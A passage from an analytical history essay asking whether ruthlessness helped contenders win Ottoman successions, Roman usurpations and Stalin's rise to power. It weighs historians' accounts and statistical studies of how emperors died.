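| 1617, Mustafa I | Mustafa, Ahmed's sons | Courtiers preferred the brother to the sons | Nobody | Had lived in the palace; people doubted his sanity |

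Excluding the revolt against Murad II, grown brothers competed for the throne in only five of these cases: 1389, 1402–13, 1481, 1511–13 and the late 1550s. Three of the contests had two contenders, one had three and one had four. If luck alone had decided them, the most ruthless contender in each would have won about two of the five, and there would have been about a 9 per cent chance of his winning four or more. So even if we knew exactly how ruthless each prince was, there are too few Ottoman contests to prove much.

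We know very little about what most of these princes were like before they took the throne. The documents that survive from those years are mostly routine. In 1547 the future Selim II ordered copper vessels for his household. In 1591 the future Mehmed III sent a man to the galleys after a court convicted him of attacking a woman. Nobody wrote these papers to flatter or discredit a sultan, so they are good evidence of what the princes did, but either a kind or a cruel man could have issued them, so they tell us little about character.

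### The contests between brothers

After an enemy killed Murad I at Kosovo in 1389, his commanders chose his son Bayezid as sultan before Bayezid's brother Yakub could compete for the throne. In an anonymous chronicle translated by Ménage and Imber, the commanders summoned Yakub by telling him that his father wanted him, then killed him in a tent. Ekinci writes that commanders, ministers and scholars urged Bayezid to have Yakub killed at once. If that is right, the killing is better evidence about Bayezid's winning coalition than about Bayezid himself.

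The next contest began in 1402, when the conqueror Timur defeated and captured Bayezid. Bayezid's sons fought over what was left of the empire. Musa killed Süleyman, and Mehmed then killed Musa. When Timur's son reproached Mehmed for killing his brothers, Mehmed replied that two rulers could not live in one country. Musa had acted on the same principle, so willingness to kill a brother does not distinguish Mehmed from Musa.

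Soldiers did much to decide the succession of 1481. The grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, favoured Cem, but the Janissaries murdered the vizier and declared Bayezid's son Korkud sultan until Bayezid arrived, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Cem offered to divide the empire, keeping Anatolia and leaving the European provinces to his brother. Bayezid refused and defeated him. Cem may have been the milder man, but his offer is weak evidence of that because people who are losing often offer to share power.

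Once he was sultan, Bayezid killed a minister he suspected of loyalty to Cem and ordered an officer to strangle Cem's son. In the letter giving that order, apparently written in his own hand, he called the killing "most urgent" and told the officer to keep it secret. Bayezid was willing to kill a child of his own family, but he wrote the letter while Cem was alive in foreign hands and still a danger to him. We cannot know what Cem would have done in his place.

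Selim I fits the claim much better. He governed Trebizond, farther from the capital than any of his brothers, and his father, Bayezid II, favoured Selim's brother Ahmed. Selim would probably have lost a race to the capital after his father's death, so he acted while Bayezid was still alive. He crossed the Black Sea to avoid his brothers in Anatolia, found support in the Balkans, fought his father's troops twice and deposed his father in 1512. According to Kunt, after two more years of fighting, Selim and his son Süleyman were the only members of the dynasty still alive. *I. Selim* (İnalcık, 2018) gives his nicknames as Yavuz, usually translated as "the Grim", and Gaddar, "the Cruel".

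Selim's readiness to attack his own father clearly helped him win. But Murad I's son Savcı had earlier rebelled against his father and died for it, and Süleyman's son Bayezid later did the same. Selim's success therefore doesn't show that such readiness usually helped.

It is also hard to separate Selim's ruthlessness from his boldness. As a governor he had fought beyond the borders of his province, taking towns to the south. EBSCO's *Reign of Bayezid II and Ottoman Civil Wars* attributes the Janissaries' support for him partly to alarm at the Safavids, the new rulers of Iran. They may have valued his willingness to fight rather than his cruelty. His choice of allies and territory mattered too. *Some Assesments About the Role of Kefe Sandjak on Throne Struggle* puts the province of Kefe, in the Crimea, at the centre of his strategy, because he had asked his father to give it to his young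 son Süleyman.

Selim first gave his brother Korkud a governorship and executed him only in 1513, after intercepting a letter in which Korkud welcomed an offer of the throne and promised the soldiers more pay. Historians still argue over whether Selim originally targeted his father or only his brothers. *The Making of Selim* (Çipa, 2017) traces how Ottoman historians reworked Selim's image over the next two centuries, so even the best case for the claim rests partly on legend.

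The more cautious brother won the last of these contests. In 1553 Süleyman had his eldest son, Mustafa, strangled on suspicion of plotting. *Osmanlı Tarih Kitaplarında III. Mehmed'in Cülusunda Öldürülen On Dokuz Şehzade Meselesi* (Demirci 2019), a study of how Ottoman historians treated the killings of 1595, describes Mustafa as the prince the public expected to rule, with scholars, poets and statesmen around him. As in the three-way duel, looking like the strongest was dangerous, though here the threat came from the reigning sultan.

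That left Selim and Bayezid. Bayezid feared that their father, Süleyman, preferred Selim, so he raised troops and marched against his brother. This was open rebellion, so Süleyman lent Selim the imperial army. Bayezid lost and fled to Iran, where the shah took large payments from both Süleyman and Selim and let Selim's agents murder Bayezid. Selim was willing to have his brother killed, but Bayezid struck first, and this ruined him because it made the sultan side with Selim.

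### Killing without a contest

The largest killings followed the most peaceful successions. Murad III killed five brothers in 1574 and Mehmed III killed nineteen in 1595, none of whom had a province or an army. These 24 deaths are more than a third of the 61 that Ekinci counts.

A report sent to the English ambassador describes how the new sultan had his nineteen brothers killed in 1595. On the night of their father's funeral, attendants led the boys in to kiss his hand. He told them not to be afraid, because he only wanted to have them circumcised. After the circumcision, a mute strangled them with handkerchiefs. Custom required the sultan to see his brothers alive and then dead, so the next day he viewed the bodies in their coffins. The writer found this full of cruelty, but added that the custom of the country "mitigates it".

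The writer treated the killing as a requirement of the role, which seems mostly right. Another EBSCO entry even describes the episode as a sign of weakness, since Mehmed was following his mother's suggestion.

However, the law code only permits fratricide and does not require it. Murad II began his reign in 1421 by sparing his brothers, as his father had wished, and killed Mustafa only after he rebelled. Murad III and Mehmed III could also have spared their brothers, though this would have meant breaking with recent custom and accepting some risk. Mehmed also went further than custom required. In 1603 he had his own son Mahmud strangled because Mahmud had said he would gladly lead the army against rebels in Anatolia, which sounded too ambitious.

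Süleyman also came to the throne without a contest, and he later killed one son on suspicion and hunted down another after a revolt. Sultans who had not fought for the throne killed their relatives about as readily as those who had. This makes it more likely that sultans killed because any living prince could replace them than because the contests had selected ruthless men.

### Did the killing prevent civil war?

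Defenders of fratricide argued that it saved many lives by taking a few. Earlier Turkish states had split among heirs and fallen to their enemies, and the war of 1402–13 nearly destroyed the Ottoman state. A defeated prince who escaped was also useful to foreign powers. Bayezid II had to pay large sums to the Knights Hospitaller and then to the papacy while they held Cem. The Syrian jurist Mar'i ibn Yusuf, who died in 1624, compared fratricide to a ruling that three people may die to protect thirty.

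Ekinci largely accepts this defence. He argues that the killings were painful but good for the state, and that the princes whom sultans spared always tried to rebel. Mustafa, however, lived through the whole of Ahmed I's reign without rebelling. A prince who expected to die if his brother won also had a strong reason to fight, so the custom probably caused some of the revolts that its defenders used to justify it. It did not prevent succession wars, which princes fought in 1481, in 1511–13 and in the 1550s, all after Mehmed II is supposed to have issued his law. Killing the loser did end his claim, though, and may have kept the wars short.

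The defence of fratricide is weakest for young children. Jurists who opposed precautionary killing said that the law cannot punish someone for a crime he might commit later. Supporters answered that the killing was a precaution, not a punishment. Ekinci cites a case from Islamic legal texts in which an enemy advances behind a line of Muslim captives. The defenders may shoot, because otherwise the enemy will take the country and kill the captives anyway. But that enemy is already attacking, whereas a baby in the palace might be a threat in fifteen years, if at all, so the sultan had time to try something else.

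Ménage and Imber infer that ordinary people never came to accept fratricide. Their evidence is the elaborate excuses in the court histories and a popular tale in which a fictitious brother of the early ruler Orhan gives up his post to become a dervish. The storyteller comments that in those days rulers consulted their brothers, and that "brother killing brother" began with Bayezid I.

The deaths of 1595 caused an outcry of public grief in Istanbul, but it did not threaten the sultan. The contemporary historian Selaniki wrote that the wailing rose to the sky, and he called the executioners tongueless and godless. Demirci thinks Selaniki avoided criticising the palace by blaming them. The princes' tutor, the poet Nev'i, wrote an elegy for them but attributed their deaths to God's command and concluded that Sultan Mehmed was enough for the garden of the state. Friedrich Seidel, an apothecary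 with the Austrian embassy who was then a prisoner in the city, recorded that people celebrated the new reign with cannon fire and fireworks a day after the burial.

### What changed after 1603

When Mehmed III died in 1603, he left two young sons, Ahmed and Mustafa, and courtiers put Ahmed on the throne. In his first order, Ahmed threatened to behead the deputy grand vizier if there was any trouble in the city. That was probably just how a sultan was expected to talk, because Ahmed went on to spare his brother.

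Nobody knows exactly why Ahmed spared Mustafa. Ahmed had no sons yet, so killing Mustafa could have ended the dynasty. Anger over the killings of 1595 may have influenced him or his advisers, and Mustafa's poor mental health perhaps made him seem harmless. But harmlessness had not saved the boys killed in 1574 and 1595, who had no followers either.

From 1617, open succession gave way to something close to fixed succession. That year Mustafa succeeded his brother Ahmed, the first time a brother had followed a sultan who had living sons. The eldest male of the dynasty gradually became the accepted heir, and by 1687 the rule was firm enough for a brother to succeed ahead of grown sons. It entered the written constitution in 1876. Instead of governing provinces, princes now waited their turn in closed quarters in the palace, often known as the *kafes*, or cage.

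The new system seems to have made sultans less competent. Kunt notes that princes now came to the throne with no experience of government, and a few with no education. Mustafa reigned for three months, returned in 1622 and soon lost the throne again. Ménage and Imber translate an account in which religious scholars proposed in 1623 to test him by asking for his own name, his father's name and the day of the week.

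Reigns also became shorter. By the dates that Ménage and Imber give, nine sultans ruled for an average of 21 years between 1413 and 1603, and six for an average of 14 years between 1603 and 1687. Ekinci's more convincing explanation is that soldiers, ministers and scholars had fewer rivals for power once no prince had a province and an army of his own. Ekinci also attributes the shorter reigns to the older age at which men now succeeded. That may hold for later centuries, but in this period several sultans came to the throne as boys and lost it when soldiers and officials deposed them.

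Killings within the family fell from 42 in the sixteenth century to five in the seventeenth and one in the eighteenth. This is weak evidence that later sultans were kinder, because the reform ended the contests but also made brothers less dangerous and established a custom of sparing them. Any of these changes could have reduced the killing.

The exceptions suggest that danger mattered a good deal. Osman II and Murad IV had grown up in the palace and had not fought for the throne, but both killed brothers when someone might have replaced them with one. Osman had his brother Mehmed killed in 1621, before leaving the capital to fight Poland. The chief mufti refused to approve the execution, so Osman got a ruling from another senior judge. Murad also killed brothers when he went on campaign, and Ekinci says he sacrificed one whom mutinous soldiers wanted to enthrone.

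The travel writer Evliya Çelebi, whose story Demirci retells, almost certainly invented a childhood ball game between these princes to match their later killings. In the story, they play in front of their father, Ahmed I. Osman injures Mehmed with the ball, and Murad bloodies the noses of Bayezid and Süleyman, explaining that they had tried to take his place. Osman later killed Mehmed, and Murad killed Bayezid and Süleyman. Evliya was writing after all five princes were dead.

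## Did Roman usurpations reward the most ruthless general?

A claimant to the Roman throne needed soldiers to proclaim him emperor. The winners usually had more legions than their rivals, were closer to Rome or joined the fighting at a better time. Septimius Severus, the victor of 193–197, is the clearest case of a winner whose ruthlessness helped him. Vespasian, who won in 69, left much of the killing to others, and some third-century emperors hardly seem to have sought the throne.

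### How a general became emperor

Augustus, the first emperor, had won power in civil wars under the name Octavian, but he never set rules for the succession. Amon (2012), in *Usurpation et coup d'État dans l'empire romain*, attributes this mainly to political caution, since Augustus claimed to have restored the Republic, which many Romans still cared about. Emperors usually tried to leave power to a son or an adopted heir, and soldiers tended to favour the ruling family, but no law obliged anyone to accept the heir.

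In practice, soldiers began the process of making an emperor by hailing a man as *imperator* (commander) and swearing to obey him. The Senate then voted him his legal powers, and a popular assembly confirmed the vote, though this step eventually lapsed. If different armies hailed different men, the armies fought and the Senate usually recognised the winner. Amon agrees with the historian Yann Le Bohec that a legitimate emperor was a successful usurper.

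Soldiers also expected a new emperor to give them cash, a gift known as a donative. Guthrie (2025), in *The Charismatic Emperors*, traces the custom to Augustus, who left the troops money in his will, perhaps to ease the accession of his stepson Tiberius. Later emperors had to give the troops money too, but in time the gift earned them little gratitude, and soldiers noticed it mainly when an emperor failed to pay.

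In his 1992 book *Den Kaiser herausfordern* ("Challenging the Emperor"), the historian Egon Flaig argued that a Roman emperor could always lose his right to rule. In his account, an emperor lasted only while the army, the Senate and the common people of Rome accepted him, and a usurper could step in once that acceptance failed. If Flaig is right, the old emperor's mistakes may explain a usurpation better than the usurper's character.

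Urban, in a review titled *Egon Flaig, Den Kaiser herausfordern*, objects that nobody could certify that an emperor had lost acceptance, so a usurper could only claim it and hope to win. Urban also thinks that personal ambition explains some challengers better, and that Flaig was wrong to treat the donative as purely symbolic rather than partly a bribe. Flaig's cases come almost entirely from 68–69 and one failed revolt twenty years later. He seems right that an emperor needed the support of several groups, but those groups were far from equal. The people of Rome could riot, but as Urban points out, they had no military force to bring down an emperor.

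### The four emperors of 68–69

In the spring of 68, a governor in Gaul named Vindex rebelled against the emperor Nero and supported Galba, an elderly governor in Spain with a single legion. The Rhine army crushed Vindex, but the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's troops in Rome, deserted Nero anyway, and he killed himself. Guthrie argues that Nero had neglected the army and mistreated its commanders, so nobody of importance resisted when Galba took over.

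Galba was willing to kill, but his severity frightened people without giving anyone a reason to defend him. The senator and historian Tacitus reports in *The Histories* (translated 2016) that Galba executed a consul-elect and a former consul without a hearing on his way to Rome, ordered the death of a troublesome commander in Africa, and entered the city after a massacre of unarmed soldiers. He also refused to pay the Guard the money its prefect had promised in his name, remarking that "he chose his soldiers, he did not buy them". Plutarch reports in *Plutarch's Lives* (translated 1926) that soldiers throughout the empire hated Galba for withholding the usual gift.

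Otho had been the first to join Galba and hoped to become his heir. In January 69 Galba instead adopted a young nobleman, Piso, and presented him to the troops without mentioning a cash gift for them. The biographer Suetonius (Perseids text) thought this omission gave Otho his opportunity. Otho bribed some of the guards, who proclaimed him emperor and murdered Galba and Piso within days of the adoption. His treachery clearly helped him, but he could be merciful. He spared Marius Celsus, who had stayed loyal to Galba, and made him a general. In April, after losing one battle, Otho killed himself although he still had troops, reportedly to prevent more bloodshed.

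Otho had lost to the Rhine legions, which had hailed Vitellius as emperor before Otho seized power. They had been looking for a candidate for months and had apparently offered the throne to their previous commander, Verginius Rufus. He turned it down, though Tacitus says people believed he was "not unwilling to rule". Galba removed Verginius and sent Vitellius to command one of the two Rhine armies, and within weeks the soldiers made Vitellius emperor. Two ambitious officers, Valens and Caecina, led the invasion of Italy while Vitellius followed behind. Their troops massacred civilians at Metz and attacked the Helvetii, a people in what is now Switzerland. Vitellius owed his throne to an angry army and to subordinates who were more energetic than he was.

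Vespasian was fighting a war in Judaea with three legions. He had accepted Galba as emperor and sent his son Titus to pay his respects. The eastern armies did not proclaim Vespasian until July 69, when two emperors were already dead. Mucianus, the governor of Syria, had four legions and could have been a rival, but backed Vespasian instead. Claes (2015) notes in *Coins with power?* that Mucianus recommended Vespasian partly because Vespasian's two grown sons offered the prospect of a stable dynasty.

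The Danube legions then joined Vespasian. One of their commanders, Antonius Primus, invaded Italy without waiting for orders and beat Vitellius's army near Cremona, which his men then sacked. Vespasian was in Egypt, which supplied much of Rome's grain. After the victory, Mucianus had Vitellius's young son killed.

Vespasian won partly because he entered late, after his rivals had weakened one another, like the worst shot in the three-way duel. He also had allies who wanted him, rather than themselves, to be emperor. His war in Judaea was brutal, but Nero had sent him to fight it and most Roman generals would have fought it the same way, so it is weak evidence of his character. Otho's betrayal of Galba and Galba's executions are stronger evidence of ruthlessness, and both men lost. Vespasian did benefit from the ruthlessness of Primus and Mucianus, so a contender may not need to be ruthless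 himself if his supporters are.

### The wars of 193–197

On the last night of 192, conspirators in the palace had the emperor Commodus strangled and offered the throne to Pertinax, a respected senator in his sixties. Pertinax paid the Guard a donative but also tried to restore discipline, and guardsmen killed him after 87 days. The Guard then took bids for the throne. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, outbid Pertinax's father-in-law by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, a sum that is hard to see as a symbolic gift.

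Three provincial governors were now actual or potential claimants to the throne. Septimius Severus governed Upper Pannonia, on the Danube, and soon had the support of the Danube and Rhine armies, which together had sixteen of the empire's thirty legions. Pescennius Niger, in Syria, had the nine eastern legions, and Clodius Albinus, in Britain, had three. Severus was also much closer to Rome than Niger, and he reached it in about two months. The Senate abandoned Julianus, and a soldier killed him in the palace. Severus then summoned the guards to parade unarmed, surrounded them with his own men and dismissed them all.

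Severus's treatment of Albinus was more deceitful. Gibbon wrote of Severus that "He promised only to betray, he flattered only to ruin". Before marching east, Severus gave Albinus the title Caesar, which implied that he would be the heir. This kept Britain quiet while Severus's generals defeated Niger. Herodian, a historian who lived through these years, says Severus had also seized the children of Niger and his officers as hostages. After Niger's defeat, Severus made his own son Caesar, and Albinus declared himself emperor. Severus narrowly beat him near Lyon in 197.

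Severus's false promise to Albinus probably helped him, because without it he might have had to fight in Gaul and Syria at once. But he might have won anyway. He had just over half the legions, which in the coalition model is enough to win without allies, although he could not safely move them all off the frontier. A general with only Albinus's three legions would probably have lost even if he had made the same false promises.

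We also do not know that Severus was the most ruthless of the three before the war. His earlier career was fairly ordinary for a senator. The *Historia Augusta*, a later collection of imperial biographies, has stories of Albinus's cruelty, but historians think its author invented much of the biography. Albinus had accepted a deal that left Niger to face Severus alone, which suggests that he was not very scrupulous either. After the war, Severus tried 64 senators for supporting Albinus and executed 29 of them, according to the senator Cassius Dio. Because Albinus lost, we cannot know how he would have treated Severus's supporters.

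### The soldiers' emperors of 235–284

In the third century, invasions on several frontiers made the armies even more important. Amon examines the period's first coup, in 235. The emperor Severus Alexander had fought an indecisive war with Persia and then went to the Rhine, where he offered the Germans money for peace. Many of his soldiers came from the Balkans and had lost relatives to German raids. They thought the offer cowardly, killed him and proclaimed Maximinus, a tough officer who had risen from the ranks. They wanted somebody who would fight the Germans, which could have favoured a harsh man, but they were more obviously looking for courage and military skill.

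Maximinus's harshness later hurt him. In 238, landowners in Africa who resented his demands for money killed one of his officials. To protect themselves, they pressed the governor, Gordian, to become emperor. Gordian was about 80 and had shown no interest in ruling. The Senate recognised him, but troops loyal to Maximinus defeated his supporters, and he hanged himself about three weeks into his reign. The Senate then chose replacements. Maximinus was besieging an Italian city when his own hungry soldiers murdered him.

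Decius was another apparently reluctant usurper. The emperor Philip sent him to the Danube in 249 to deal with a mutiny, and the mutineers hailed him as emperor. Later writers say he accepted only because the soldiers threatened to kill him. A usurper had good reason to tell this story, true or not. But a general who refused such an offer was in danger both from the soldiers and from an emperor who might no longer trust him. A successful commander could therefore become a contender even if he had little ambition.

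Money was not enough to win. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, and Macrianus, the official who controlled Valerian's war treasure, had his two sons proclaimed emperors in the east. Claes shows that the sons also took over one of Valerian's mints and copied his coin designs to look like his rightful successors. One son marched west with Macrianus, and generals serving Valerian's son Gallienus defeated them. The other son died soon afterwards in Syria.

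Both restraint and a reputation for severity could get an emperor killed. Postumus ruled Gaul as a breakaway emperor for about nine years, until 269, when his soldiers killed him for refusing to let them plunder Mainz. The emperor Aurelian was notoriously strict, though he spared Tetricus, a defeated rival, and gave him a governorship in Italy. In 275 a secretary who feared punishment forged a list of officers whom Aurelian supposedly meant to execute, and the officers believed it and murdered him.

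Diocletian ended this run of coups. In 284 the young emperor Numerian died on the way back from Persia, and the officers chose Diocletian, who commanded the bodyguard. In front of the assembled army he accused the prefect Aper of murdering Numerian and killed him with his own sword. Aper may have been guilty, but killing him also removed a rival and perhaps silenced a witness. In 285 Diocletian fought Numerian's brother Carinus, who may have been winning when his own men killed him. Diocletian then kept Carinus's chief minister in office. He was ruthless when it suited him, but he owed his final victory to Carinus's officers.

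Too little is known about the losers to compare them systematically with the winners. The history site Brewminate counts 28 emperors and 38 usurpers between 235 and Diocletian's time, though such totals depend on who is included. Claes writes that most of what survives about the unsuccessful usurpers is short, exaggerated anecdotes. She studied the coins of fifteen usurpers from the years 253–285. Coins can show whether a man wanted the whole empire or mainly the support of one region, but not whether he was crueller than the man who beat him.

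### How dangerous was the throne?

Two statistical studies measure how long emperors lasted before they died violently. In one, the engineer Joseph Saleh treated emperors like machine parts that might fail, according to his publisher's summary, *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019). Of the 69 rulers he studied, from Augustus to Theodosius (died 395), 43 died by assassination, by suicide or in combat. The risk of violent death was high in the first year, fell for about seven years and rose again after twelve.

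*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) reprints Saleh's fitted curve, which can be used to calculate the yearly risks. An emperor had about a 16 per cent chance of dying violently in his first year. If he was still ruling after seven years, his chance for the next year was between 4 and 5 per cent, and by the fifteenth year it had risen again to about 14 per cent. Of the 69 emperors, 43 died violently at any time, so a Georgia Tech article cannot be right that two-thirds of them, or 46, died violently in their first year.

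The late rise in risk depends on few emperors. Nero, Domitian, Severus Alexander and Gallienus all died violently after roughly 13 to 15 years in power, for quite different reasons. Saleh suggests that an emperor could wear out like an old component, but the pattern may be partly coincidence.

Ramos and colleagues fitted a different curve to the same 69 rulers, then extended the analysis to 175 by adding the later eastern emperors up to 1453. For the first group, they found that the risk fell until year 13 and then jumped. Their model also allows for some emperors who would never die violently, however long they ruled. Summaries have confused this estimated share with the share who actually died of other causes:

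| Rulers studied | Died violently | Did not die violently | Estimated share who never would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69, up to 395 | 43 (62%) | 26 (38%) | 24.8% |
| 175, up to 1453 | 76 (43%) | 99 (57%) | 40.4% |

The last two columns differ because some men died of illness soon after taking power. Titus, for example, probably died naturally after two years. Statisticians call his record "censored" because we don't know whether he would have died violently had he lived longer. The model assumes that some emperors like him would have, so it puts the share who were truly safe at about 25 per cent instead of 38.

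*Only one in four Western Roman emperors died of natural causes* (Arantes, 2021) misreported the 24.8 per cent as the share of natural deaths. The mistake is understandable, because Ramos and colleagues write in their discussion that three out of four emperors suffered a violent death. Arantes also says that 30 per cent of all 175 emperors died violently, but that figure probably refers to the 106 later emperors, of whom 33 (31 per cent) died violently.

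These studies show that being emperor was extremely dangerous, but they do not measure character. Pertinax was killed because he was strict with the Guard and Commodus because people close to him feared for their lives, but the studies count both simply as violent deaths. Saleh concluded that an important cause of the killings was "intrinsic to the actors themselves", meaning their motives and ambitions. He may be right, but he had no data on motives. The studies also start when a man becomes emperor, so they cannot show how he differed from the men he defeated.

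Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who took power in other ways. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. They suggest that heirs had more peaceful reigns. But usurpers were especially common during the invasions of the third century, when any emperor was in danger. The study's comparison of periods cannot show whether the difference came from the era or from how emperors took power, because it groups the quiet second century with most of the chaotic third.

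### Were heirs any kinder?

Four of the emperors with the worst reputations, Caligula, Nero, Domitian and Commodus, came to the throne peacefully, each succeeding a relative. Trajan and Marcus Aurelius, two of the most admired, gained it through adoption. Vespasian, a usurper, has a better reputation than his son Domitian. This is fairly good evidence that contests for the throne were not the main source of cruel emperors, though the men also differed in age when they took power. Caligula was 24 and Commodus was 18 when his father's death left him to rule alone, while Marcus was 39 and Trajan 44.

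Adoption sometimes involved force or family feeling too. In 97, soon after the Guard mutinied and humiliated him, the emperor Nerva adopted Trajan, who commanded an army on the Rhine. Trajan later summoned the leaders of the mutiny and got rid of them. Amon, following earlier historians, rejects the old idea that emperors of this period adopted the best man on principle. Marcus, unlike his four predecessors, had a surviving son, Commodus, and left the empire to him.

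These reputations come largely from senators, who judged emperors partly by how they treated the Senate. Guthrie summarises the historian Aloys Winterling's argument that Caligula's supposed madness was an attempt to rule openly as an autocrat and stop flattering senators. That would explain some of his strange insults, but he could still have been cruel. Trajan treated the Senate with respect, and the senator Pliny gave a long speech praising him in his presence.

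Victors had even more influence over their own reputations. Tacitus, who complained that flattery and hatred had both spoiled the histories of the emperors, admitted that Vespasian had started him on his career and that Vespasian's sons had advanced it. He also remarked that people believed in the omens of Vespasian's rise only after Vespasian had won. Cassius Dio wrote a pamphlet about the dreams and omens that had foretold Severus's rise to the throne, and sent it to him. Writers could disagree even about the outcome of a recent war. Amon shows that Herodian described Severus Alexander's Persian campaign as a defeat, while later Latin writers, who admired the emperor as a friend of the Senate, described it as a triumph.

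Senators also recorded the deaths of other senators much more carefully than those of anyone else. We know how many senators Severus executed in 197, but not how many Dacians died when Trajan conquered their kingdom, in what is now Romania. Trajan fought that war for gold and his own glory, and the deaths did not harm his reputation.

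## Did Stalin win because he was the most ruthless Bolshevik?

Joseph Stalin does not appear to have won the succession to Lenin by being more ruthless than his rivals. He had most of Lenin's other leading colleagues killed, but he executed none of his main rivals until 1936, seven years after he had beaten them all. During the contest he won votes in committees, often as the apparent moderate, and some of the men he defeated had done more than he had to defend or direct terror.

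### From Lenin's stroke to Stalin's victory

The Bolsheviks had no rule for replacing Lenin. He headed the government, but his authority came from having founded and led the party, and a successor could not inherit that by taking his office. Formally, a party congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the ruling Politburo. Whoever kept a majority in these bodies would rule.

In April 1922 the party newspaper, Pravda, listed Stalin at the head of a three-man secretariat in a short notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922). The secretariat kept the party's records and assigned its officials to posts. The historian Siegelbaum writes in *Lenin's Succession* that people did not regard it as a particularly grand institution. Lenin had his first stroke in May.

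The other contenders seemed better placed than Stalin. Trotsky ran the Red Army, which he had led to victory in the civil war of 1918–21. Zinoviev headed the party in Petrograd (later Leningrad) and the Communist International, which directed Communist parties abroad. Kamenev ran Moscow's city government, and Bukharin edited Pravda. The Soviet leader Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 99 per cent of his audience had known very little about Stalin before 1924 (quoted in *Revolution and Politics in Russia*).

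In December 1922 and January 1923 Lenin, seriously ill, dictated a series of notes on the party's leaders. He criticised Stalin for his "hastiness and administrative impulsiveness" in a dispute over bringing Georgia into the Soviet Union, and Trotsky for "excessive self-assurance". In an addition to these notes, he called Stalin "too rude" (*Letter to the Congress*, 1922). He thought this fault tolerable among Communists but not in a general secretary, and proposed replacing Stalin. Another stroke in March 1923 left Lenin unable to speak, and he died in January 1924.

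Trotsky had meanwhile quarrelled with the rest of the Politburo. He was ill for much of 1923 and missed many of its meetings, so his colleagues held some at his flat to work out a compromise on how the party should run itself. In early December they thought they had reached one. Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, describes their fury when, within days, Trotsky began publishing articles that attacked the party's leadership and called for members to elect their own local committees.

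By May 1924, when the Central Committee heard Lenin's notes, Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev had allied against Trotsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep his post, though they could have used the notes to remove him, and they prevented an open debate at that month's party congress. In the autumn Trotsky published an essay reminding everyone that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the seizure of power in October 1917. This embarrassed the two men who might have helped him against Stalin. Trotsky lost his military post in January 1925.

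With Trotsky weakened, the alliance broke up. Zinoviev and Kamenev turned on Stalin at the congress of December 1925 and lost by 559 votes to 65. Stalin's main partner was now Bukharin, who like him supported the New Economic Policy, under which peasants farmed their own land and sold their surplus. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces with Trotsky in 1926, but the three could no longer win a vote. The party expelled Trotsky in 1927, and Stalin deported him in early 1929.

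Bukharin was the last of Stalin's serious rivals to fall. In the winter of 1927–28 peasants were holding back grain because there was little to buy with the money they got for it. Stalin sent officials to seize it, and soon began to push for collective farms. Bukharin objected, along with Rykov, who headed the government, and Tomsky, who headed the trade unions. Stalin accused them of a "rightist deviation". During 1929 Bukharin lost control of Pravda and then his seat on the Politburo.

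The first of these alliances resembles the coalition model with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, except that Zinoviev and Kamenev wrongly thought Stalin was too weak to dominate them once Trotsky was gone.

### Control of appointments

The usual explanation for Stalin's victory is his power over jobs. The historian Robert Daniels described a "circular flow of power" in which the general secretary appointed local party secretaries, who influenced which delegates went to the congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which kept the general secretary in office. *Stalin as General Secretary* (Harris, 2009) summarises this as a bargain in which Stalin gave the secretaries security in return for votes.

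Harris doubts that the bargain existed in this form. The party had about 20,000 members in February 1917 and more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The secretariat could barely keep track of them, and according to one of its own records, it was assigning officials "completely blindly". Harris found very little evidence in the archives that Stalin chose people for their loyalty to him.

He gives another reason why local secretaries supported Stalin. Their organisations were short of money and competent staff, and feuds between officials often brought work to a halt. Trotsky wanted members, many of them barely educated, to elect the secretaries, and wanted to stop higher officials from assigning people to posts. Secretaries thought this would make their work impossible, and it would also have put their jobs at risk. They could therefore back the Politburo majority without being loyal to Stalin.

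Harris's evidence seems strong against the idea that Stalin handpicked thousands of followers. It is weaker against the claim that he placed allies in the posts that mattered most, which was all he needed to do, because officials who do favours for their friends rarely record the reason. In 1923, for example, the leadership moved Rakovsky, a friend of Trotsky's, from the head of Ukraine's government to a diplomatic post in London. The vote of December 1925 also suggests that local bosses controlled their delegations, since Zinoviev's support came almost entirely from Leningrad, where he controlled the party organisation. Stalin's allies took over that organisation after Zinoviev lost.

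If appointments decided the contest, luck mattered a lot. Stalin got the job while Lenin was still well enough to supervise him, but within two months Lenin was incapacitated. Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the timing was lucky, but that Stalin was also unusually skilled at turning the post into a dictatorship.

### Policies, mistakes and fear of Trotsky

Stalin's policies were popular with party officials. He argued that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions abroad. After those revolutions had failed, this message was more encouraging than Trotsky's. The economy was recovering under the New Economic Policy until about 1927. The Hoover Institution, summarizing Kotkin's account, attributes Stalin's rise to hard work and cunning, but also to a belief that he stood for the principles of the revolution.

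Stalin's rivals made his victory easier. Trotsky had fought with Lenin for years and joined the Bolsheviks only in mid-1917, which hurt him in a contest over who was Lenin's most faithful follower. He was also the contender the others feared most. Bolsheviks knew the history of the French Revolution well, and many worried that a victorious army leader like Trotsky would become another Napoleon. History Today's *Stalin and the Communist Party in the 1920s* notes that hardly anybody at the time, even among the other contenders, thought Stalin could compete with Trotsky.

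Ruthlessness might still explain how Stalin used these advantages. He dropped Zinoviev and Kamenev when he no longer needed them, then did the same to Bukharin. But Zinoviev and Kamenev also turned against him and joined Trotsky, whom they had spent two years denouncing. Stalin's change of policy in 1928 may have been partly a trick, since he took up the rapid industrialisation that Trotsky's side had been demanding, but the grain shortage was real and he had supported the old policy for as long as it worked.

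The contest gave the rivals little opportunity for the worst kinds of ruthlessness. Losers were demoted, expelled and exiled. Secret police harassed the opposition, especially from 1927, but nobody won a Politburo vote in these years by murdering a member. A willingness to deceive and betray probably helped Stalin, but there is no good evidence that a willingness to kill helped him.

### The contenders before 1928

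All five main contenders belonged to a party that had taken power by force and kept it through terror. They were ruthless by most people's standards, as one would expect if joining such a party selected for ruthlessness. It is harder to judge how ruthless they were compared with each other.

| Contender | Harshest conduct before 1928 | Signs of moderation before 1928 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
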